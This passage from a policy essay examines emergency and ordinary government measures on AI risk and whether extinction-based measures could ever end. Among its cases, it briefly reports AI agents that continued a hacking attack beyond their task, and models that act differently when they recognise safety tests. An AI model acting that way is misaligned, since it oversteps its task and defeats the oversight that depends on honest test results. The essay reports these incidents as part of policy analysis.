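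Altman accepts that the government should decide who sees such work and when, and calls code-breaking a special case. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagrees about slowing down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her objection is strong because several companies found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too. A pause can still help if people use the time to replace vulnerable systems.

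There are two American precedents. The first is nuclear weapons designs, which are secret from the moment someone thinks of them. A clearance requirement for theoretical mathematics would move cryptography some way in that direction. The second is commercial encryption. Until 1996 the government classed strong commercial encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software companies complained of lost sales, foreign competitors offered similar products, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled that the controls violated free speech. The government dropped most of them in January 2000. Companies could show what those controls cost, and judges could overrule them. Both are difficult with a confidential request.

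### China's export list and emergency plan

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft would cover running a restricted model on computers overseas, but not using one through a website or app. It is narrower on that point than Lutnick's letter. The draft would also exempt technology that companies had already made public.

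Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The requirement is therefore temporary, but a permanent control will probably replace it.

China's emergency planning treats AI more like a natural hazard than an enemy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". Two months later Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe and controllable. Guidance for AI companies followed in September, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

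The guidance follows the four stages of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The law also requires officials to stop emergency measures once they have controlled or removed the threat. This is the clearest exit rule attached to any government's AI planning, but the same officials decide when the threat is under control. China's handling of COVID-19 is a reason for caution, because the government kept severe restrictions until December 2022, months after most of Europe had relaxed theirs, and abandoned them within weeks of street protests.

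So far this is preparation. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules still mainly cover content and ordinary security, and that rules for catastrophes remain underdeveloped. Since 2023, companies have had to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment, which includes a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". This is more intrusive than anything in the American order, but it is a published rule that applies to the whole industry. It therefore belongs to normal politics as Wæver and Buzan define it, since their definition depends on the standards of the society concerned.

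### Hackers, spies and rivals

Officials justify acting quickly by pointing to how fast AI is improving. In June 2026 the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems and said the timeline was "not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Lutnick sent his letter about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, sooner than almost any legislature could have passed a law.

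The case for secrecy is good for some technical details but weak for the procedure for reviewing AI models. Publishing a method for breaking encryption would help thieves, and intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. They also wanted to warn the public without causing panic. Classifying a hacking test is defensible too, since its details might show attackers which techniques work. But these reasons do not explain why the administration hides the review procedure, including who decides and what a company must do. VandeHei, who broadly approves of the NSA's involvement, writes that it is "not entirely clear" why.

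The known grounds for these measures are cyberattack, espionage, control over a military supplier, and competition between the United States and China, not extinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Trump's order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The timing also fits, since one model that was good at hacking led to an export order within months, whereas three years of prominent warnings about extinction led to declarations and research institutes.

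This finding has limits. The framework is unpublished and may cover loss of control. Some officials may privately worry about human survival while citing grounds that existing law recognises. The warnings may also have made governments more willing to believe that AI was dangerous at all. Still, people who blame these particular measures on talk of extinction have little evidence.

None of the American measures has a set end date. The 30-day limit in Trump's order applies to the government's early access to each model, not to the programme itself. The cryptography request has the most obvious stopping point, because much of the reason for it would disappear once banks, governments and websites had moved to encryption that the new methods cannot break. However, nobody has publicly said that the request would end then.

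### Ordinary laws on catastrophic risk

The fear that people could lose control of AI appears more clearly in ordinary legislation. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The plan must cover cyberattacks, models that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models that evade their developers' control. Companies must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

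California passed SB 53 after open debate. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that technology companies had fought. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Trump signed an order against state AI laws the same month, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

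The European Union's AI Act also imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show they comply by following a code of practice, which lists four catastrophic risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the code gives its developer two days to report it.

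Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict or recall a model. In principle, it can do much of what Lutnick did in June, but it acts under a published law, and the EU's courts can overturn its fines. The drawback is the delay, since the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before those powers took effect. Under both the Act and SB 53, companies still carry out much of the testing themselves.

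SB 53 and the AI Act have no general expiry date either. But unlike with the secret model reviews, outsiders can read the rules, challenge how officials apply them and elect legislators to change them.

### Human survival in a consumer-protection case

Campaigners have made the most drastic demand based on human survival, through the courts. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

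The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. That is hard when the alleged harm is a future catastrophe. The state's Supreme Court made it easier in 2023 by letting an organisation count the staff time it had spent responding to a company's conduct as such a loss. Even so, a judge may doubt that a consumer law gives a court the authority to stop an industry.

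If the plaintiffs won everything they asked for, the result would restrict AI development far more than any government measure in the table. But the companies could first question the evidence in public, and then appeal.

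## Whether a claim of extinction risk can ever be declared over

Governments have justified their exceptional AI measures by citing hacking, espionage and rivalry. Some of these dangers can pass, as when engineers fix a software flaw or banks replace their encryption. A government that adopted exceptional measures to prevent human extinction would find it harder to say when to end them, because nobody can say when extinction will stop being possible.

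The argument that such measures would never end has four premises:

1. Extinction would be final, so people could not learn from it and correct their mistake.
2. Years without a disaster prove little about the risk.
3. The stakes are so large that even a tiny probability justifies action.
4. Dangerous systems become cheaper to build, so more people can build them and controls must tighten.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to reject every proposal to end the measures. Someone worried about civil liberties might offer the argument as a warning, but people who fear extinction might accept its conclusion as necessary for survival.

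### A mistake that nobody survives

During the pandemic, officials could relax a rule and bring it back if the figures worsened. They can't test the risk of extinction this way, because extinction is irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states therefore have a legal duty to regulate AI under the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against serious dangers before scientists have proved them, because waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

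The first premise is true of extinction itself. But technologies often fail in smaller ways first, and people can study those failures. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and one noted that its "peers" were doing the same. The evaluation group METR investigated and classed the incident as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended.

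Developers can learn from a failure like that. They would have no such chance with a system that behaved well until it could take control, so the premise is most convincing for a sudden takeover.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p every year. The chance of getting through n years without one is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often set the upper limit on p at the value that would make n years without a catastrophe only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. So it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk is below 0.1%.

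By this method, the 81 years since Nagasaki rule out only a yearly risk of nuclear attack above about 3.6%. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT rule out only a yearly risk from AI above 53%, using the exact formula.

Even these figures overstate how much quiet years can show. Companies keep releasing more capable models, and quiet years with the old ones are weak evidence about the new ones. Quiet years under exceptional measures are also evidence about the risk with those measures in place, but an official deciding whether to end them needs to know the risk without them. Some philosophers add that people can only look back on a history that humanity survived, which makes the record even less informative about extinction.

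The second premise is therefore right about waiting, but people have other ways to learn whether a risk is real. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, and the United States tested the bomb three years later. The physicists could settle this claim about extinction by calculation, without waiting for thousands of years without a catastrophe, because they understood the physics well enough.

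Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the test to explain why a finding of negligible risk should be treated with some suspicion. If a disaster happens despite such a finding, a hidden flaw in the analysis is a more likely explanation than extraordinary bad luck.

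Developers can also run trials of AI systems far faster than years pass. Three million trials without a failure put the failure rate below about one in a million per trial, but at that rate a system that performed a billion tasks a day could still fail a thousand times a day. The trials also count only if the system behaves the same way in real use. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests later refused harmful requests more often in such tests. He also cites a proof that no finite number of observations can generally certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. He accepts that these limits apply to general guarantees and that a restricted system with a narrow task may be much easier to check.

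AI developers don't yet have anything as good as the calculation about the atmosphere. In June 2026 a researcher who had recently founded the non-profit Resolution told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that he thought the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

### How the size of the loss changes the threshold

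A government that compared costs and benefits would keep a measure as long as

(cut in yearly risk) × L > C

where C is the measure's yearly cost and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. Suppose the measure costs $1 trillion a year and each life is worth $1 million, which is well below the figure American regulators use. The result then depends almost entirely on whose lives the government counts.

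| Lives counted | L | Smallest yearly cut in risk that justifies the measure | Quiet years needed to rule out a risk that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | $8 × 10^15 | 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 10^16 future people | $10^22 | 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion |

Thirty billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. The figure of 10^16 future people is the researcher Jason Matheney's low estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites it in a critique of research on existential risk.

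Many people who fear AI put the yearly risk far above 1 in 8,000, so they can justify acting now without counting future lives. Future lives matter more when the risk has fallen and somebody proposes to stop. Suppose experts argue strongly that the yearly risk is now negligible, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a hidden flaw, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall yearly risk is then at least one in a million. That is low enough to end the measure if the government counts only people alive now. If it counts 10^16 future people, the risk is 10,000 times too high, and no realistic safety argument could meet that standard.

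Cremer and Kemp compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers someone an enormous number of happy days in return for their wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but a large enough reward, multiplied by even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and some philosophers would rather accept handing over the wallet. But a government needs some threshold if it is ever to declare an emergency over.

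Counting unborn people as equal to the living is also an ethical choice that few people have made. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Only some of those philosophers would add up future lives in this way.

### Cheaper technology and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's vulnerable world argument is the fullest case for the fourth premise. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not remove such common materials from circulation, and scientists would keep rediscovering the method. Punishment would not deter the few people who wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves.

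Bostrom suggests that if technology keeps advancing, some future invention may make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, no institution can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people have very varied motives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

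Bostrom sees limited promise in halting research or changing people's motives, which leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. At $140 per person per year, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, close to the figure used for C above. He adds that governments might have to build such a system before the dangerous invention appears, because construction would take years and there might be little warning.

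It is hard to see when such surveillance could end. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes when people can affordably prevent the damage, or when they lose the ability to cause it. But the surveillance would also guard against inventions that nobody has made yet, so it would still be needed after one vulnerability closed.

Something similar could happen with AI. If a dangerous system cost $1 billion to build and the cost halved every year, it would cost about $1 million after ten years. Inspectors who once watched a few data centres would have to watch thousands of organisations.

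But falling costs do not always favour attackers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Defenders can use cheap AI too. A software company can find a flaw and send out a repair overnight, whereas vaccinating a population against a new virus takes months. As AI gets cheaper, controls on hacking might therefore loosen while controls on biological weapons tighten.

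### The risks of the measures themselves

The comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the possibility that the measures could cause a catastrophe of their own. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow a better alternative. Both he and the philosopher Toby Ord count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so by their own definitions its probability belongs in the sum:

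(cut in yearly risk − yearly risk added by the measure) × L > C

If L is $10^22, the cost of $1 trillion hardly matters, and the result depends on which of the two risks is larger. Suppose permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and surveillance cut the yearly risk of extinction by two in a million but raised the yearly risk of tyranny by three in a million. The measure would then do a net $10 quadrillion of expected harm a year. The huge value of L, which had made the measure seem impossible to end, would become an overwhelming reason to end it. But nobody can measure either risk that precisely, so this calculation cannot justify either keeping the measure forever or ending it.

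Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk". They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert their authority and hide it. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This pattern could also arise because governments use more provisions in disasters that are worse in ways the study did not account for.

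Cremer and Kemp are a little unfair to Bostrom when they call surveillance his preferred solution, because his paper gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. But a busy official could miss that, because the paper's summary of policy implications says a general defence against such inventions would require worldwide surveillance.

Cremer and Kemp would rather halt specific dangerous technologies, an option they think Bostrom and Ord dismiss too quickly. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. The case is encouraging, but weather modification was easy to give up because it had never shown much military value.

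They also want citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies to judge proposals for reducing existential risk, and expect those bodies to reject extreme measures. Congress gave reason to doubt this after the attacks of September 2001, when it authorised an open-ended war almost unanimously. Democratic bodies may be better at ending such measures once the initial fear has faded. Canada's Parliament, for example, let the country's preventive arrest power lapse in 2007.

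In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry worry about combining the urgency of a threat with the vagueness of a risk. People can sometimes see when a threat has passed, but there is always some risk of harm later. If governments answer risks with measures designed for threats, those measures can spread widely and have no natural end. Hobson and Corry also fear that powerful states would decide what protecting humanity requires and present their own interests as everyone's.

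This is a convincing account of how lock-in could happen, but governments can also handle a risk through regulation. So far they have mostly responded to fears of losing control of AI with ordinary laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

### A dangerous transition or a lasting danger

Whether the danger from AI can end depends partly on what kind of risk it is. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, lasts as long as people stay in a certain situation, and the total risk grows with time. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new situation, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 10% after about 105 years and 63% after a thousand, while a one-off step risk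 of 10% stays at 10%.

If AI is a transition risk, governments might need exceptional measures only until the transition is over. Bostrom's more recent work takes roughly this view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

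*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts daily deaths worldwide at 170,000, a figure that yields a rough rule for ending the pause. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, each year of delay results in about 62 million deaths, or 0.8% of everyone alive. Another year's pause is worthwhile only if the extra safety work lowers the chance of killing everyone by at least 0.8 percentage points. If the calculation includes 10^16 future people, the pause should continue as long as another year lowers that chance by at least about 1 in 160 million.

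Bostrom's argument shocked people who knew him for his work on preventing existential risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. People may also disagree about when to stop waiting because they have different things to gain. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An ageing executive might therefore sensibly end a pause earlier than the rest of humanity would want.

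Friederich and Dung doubt that the transition would have a clear end. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, may be a matter of degree, may not be mainly technical and may not be realistically achievable. They also warn that the common talk of "solving" alignment, as if it were a mainly technical project that either succeeds or fails, may encourage faster development than is responsible.

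The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", as Großmann quotes it. If Friederich and Dung are right, people could argue indefinitely about whether researchers had met that condition. Großmann thinks solving alignment is the wrong goal, because people's values conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI itself, and systems that each behave well can still do harm together. He concludes that AI safety is a continuing task.

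Governments can end an emergency even if the danger never ends. They have dropped most of their exceptional measures against HIV and COVID-19, although both diseases still kill people. If AI is a state risk, governments can still leave emergency politics, provided that ordinary law can keep the risk low.

Ord's idea of existential security is compatible with this. *What is existential security* quotes his book *The Precipice* (2020), which defines it as a condition where existential risk "is low and stays low". Nathan Sears used the phrase instead for a security policy centred on human survival. Ord calls zero risk an impossible target and says that pursuing it could do harm. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If it started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential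 catastrophe. Research bodies and regulators could work towards such a decline for centuries without secrecy or rule by decree.

Ord proposes that humanity first reach safety, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future to pursue. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether humanity's potential is safe until they agree on what that potential is. This objection is strong when the feared outcome is stagnation or a flawed future, but weaker when it is extinction, which they acknowledge nearly everyone wants to avoid.

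### Harm that builds up gradually

Most of these arguments are about one decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms from AI could instead accumulate until society can no longer recover from a shock. In her scenario, years of manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights weaken institutions and trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to cooperate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

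The lock-in argument is weaker here because most of these harms are not final. People can measure unemployment or fraud, try a remedy, and try another if it fails. Some exceptional measures could also make matters worse, since surveillance and the loss of rights are among the harms that bring society closer to collapse.

An exit from emergency politics would also look different for gradual harm than for a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh thinks a sudden takeover calls for central control, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For gradual harm, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. These bodies could never declare the risk over, but they could do most of their work under ordinary law. It would be hard to know when the accumulated damage was close to a point of no return. Kasirzadeh leaves open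 how to set that threshold, and a government could exploit the uncertainty to claim that the threshold is always near.

### The seven conditions applied to AI

The older emergencies suggest seven conditions that can help exceptional measures end. AI meets more of these conditions when the feared harm is hacking than when it is extinction.

Remedies exist for software flaws and weak encryption, but there is no agreed remedy for losing control of AI. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could replace more general ones in some work, but not in everything companies want general agents to do. The ozone case suggests that companies will invest more in substitutes once they expect limits on the original product.

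Officials also lack an indicator as easy to read as hospital admissions. They have test results and incident reports, but fewer bad results could mean either that a model is safer or that it recognises the tests. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that gradual progress would make the danger visible in existing systems, so people would no longer have to extrapolate. That could help governments agree to start a measure, but it would help less with ending one, because a single example can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

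Ord also thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because their leaders would want to protect their own families and countries. For now the two governments are restricting each other's access to technology, although each would benefit if the other kept control of its AI systems. Judging by détente, an agreement could relax controls on trade and research while leaving military AI as secret as before.

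Ending these measures would not always hurt the same people as introducing them did. Companies that have learned to work with the secret American review might lose an advantage over newcomers if it ended, and intelligence agencies would lose their early look at new models. Compensation isn't relevant to the agencies, but they are well placed to argue for delay. Countries that gave up advanced AI under an international limit would also lose, and would probably want something in return, as China and India did when they gave up CFCs.

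Permanent bodies already do some of the routine work on AI, and they are much more likely to bring it back into normal politics if they answer to a court. Courts can overturn the European Commission's fines, but companies have no enforceable rights under the American review of new models.

The American measures have no expiry dates. Adding expiry dates might not achieve much if officials could renew their own powers, as presidents do with the emergency declared in September 2001, because an official could always say that a year without a disaster doesn't prove the danger has passed. A legislature could more usefully ask at each deadline what the measure has achieved and what new risks it has created.

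Public pressure depends on whether people notice the measures. Anthropic's customers noticed at once when it disabled two models in June 2026, though private bargaining probably did more than their complaints to end the government's order. If a secret review delayed a new model by a month, few people would know about the model or the delay, so hardly anyone would campaign for its release.

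## Exit conditions in proposed AI rules, and the case for ordinary regulation

People who propose a new limit on AI can say in advance what would end the limit and who would decide, even though they cannot promise to eventually prove that extinction has become impossible. The table compares five proposals.

| Proposal | What would start it | What would end it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban by governments | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Not specified |
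| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, November 2025 | An agreement led by the United States and China | No end date, but the drafters want a halt until people can build superintelligence safely | The American and Chinese governments, at first |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to February 2026 | A model too dangerous for the company's safeguards | Better safeguards | Anthropic |
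| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | An incident such as a loss of control | The secretary lifts the order | Secretary of homeland security |
| California's shutdown proposal, November 2026 | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | The state lifts the order | State officials |

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text of the one-sentence superintelligence statement, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably.

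Read strictly, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for lifting a ban, so a government could keep it even if both were met. Neither condition includes a numerical threshold.

A survey could measure consensus. When Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, 38% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. A government could announce that it would lift the ban once fewer than 5% answered that way in two consecutive surveys. People would argue about who counts as a researcher, since many of the best-informed work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban. A standing panel like the ozone treaty's would probably do better than a poll, because its members have to publish the evidence behind their conclusions.

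Public support is easier to measure but harder to define, because it is unclear whose support counts. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports the campaign's own polling, in which 64% of Americans surveyed agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. A superintelligence built in California would affect Nigerians too. In practice, each country's legislature would have to decide whether its public had agreed.

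### A treaty of unlimited duration

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft treaty a month later, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describe the halt in a shorter conference version. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train an equivalent model from scratch, though people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

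The agreement has no end date, and a country could leave on 12 months' notice. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft by other campaigners, would require six months' notice and, as is standard in arms-control treaties, a statement of the extraordinary events that have jeopardised the departing country's supreme interests.

MIRI's drafters wanted to make it harder to leave their proposed treaty, because one departure could restart the race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). They write that "no Party or non-Party can be allowed to create ASI", so a country that withdrew could still face action to stop it from building ASI.

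The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades. They say that nobody, including regulators, currently knows how to align such a system with human values. Nobody could therefore show now that the condition for ending the halt had been met. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with only two members, and each would have something to gain from a finding that it had been met. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the current course creates more.

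A fixed end date would remove the need to prove safety. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to expand, and could focus their lobbying on the renewal decision. End dates suit emergency powers better than they suit restraints, as the expiry of New START showed.

Notice periods raise a similar problem. Four months would be short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that mistrusted its partners might find a year's notice too long.

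### Limits that governments adjust

The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed its limits repeatedly without having to decide whether the danger had ended. Under an AI treaty, governments could similarly meet every two years, hear from a scientific panel, and vote on the limit for training runs. Supporters of a higher limit would have to show only that the next step was acceptable, not that superintelligence is safe. MIRI's draft also lets the parties change its thresholds, so it could accommodate such a timetable.

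AI would be harder to manage this way than CFCs. A tonne of CFC-12 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, a limit of 10^24 operations would, after five years, allow developers to build systems that had once required 3.2 × 10^25. Governments would have to halve the limit every year to keep it equally strict, and if they failed to agree on a cut, the rule would loosen.

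Mistakes would also be harder to reverse. Governments that allowed too much CFC production could cut it the next year, but if they allowed someone to train a dangerous model, copies might be on computers all over the world before they could tighten the rules. Both problems are reasons for small steps and for a limit that tightens automatically unless the parties vote otherwise.

### Company promises to pause

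Several AI companies have published if-then commitments. If a model shows a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will adopt particular safeguards before going further. Anthropic's 2023 version included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The pause had a clear end, since the company could resume once the safeguards were ready.

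It is much less clear when such a pause should start. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it had not confirmed this. A less cautious company could have concluded from the same results that the model had not reached the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies' thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

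In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally well in 2023. The company ended the commitment by rewriting it, without having to meet any test, which is always possible when the same organisation writes, applies and can amend a rule.

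Mengesha and colleagues want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce these commitments. That would answer Anthropic's objection, since its rivals would have to stop too. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that China could use the same approach for the prevention and warning stages of its emergency system.

### Shutdown orders in Congress and California

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. In November, Lieu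 was still urging Congress to pass the bill before the end of the session.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and at that rate a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

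These triggers are clear, but they would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the grounds for an order, but the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve a system the company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

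California's proposal has a looser trigger. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. He revived the idea in September 2026, amid alarm about rogue AI incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November he went further, proposing that the state itself could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

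Accounts of what would trigger the power differ. In *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, Saxena (2026) reports that it would apply when a system poses an imminent danger and its developer cannot or will not contain it. In *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Johnson (2026) mentions only companies that refuse to act. Only the first account covers a company that tries to contain its system and fails.

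The summaries of both plans explain when officials could order a shutdown but set no test for lifting one. Saxena's version of the trigger suggests an obvious test, which is to end the order once the developer shows it can contain the system. Aviation regulators already work this way. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. American regulators let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and they approved new pilot training. They had to judge the safety of that aircraft, not of flying in general. But regulators grounded it only after a second crash, and people who fear extinction from AI do not expect a chance to act after a first disaster.

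Newsom's plan also includes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. On 7 December California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An essay published by Lawfare argues that emergency measures should meet stricter conditions if they move policy in a new direction than if they restore the earlier state of affairs. A shutdown does the latter, but a cap could change what companies build for years, so there is a stronger case for leaving it to ordinary debate instead of treating it as an emergency measure.

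### Frazier's warning and the case for writing powers in advance

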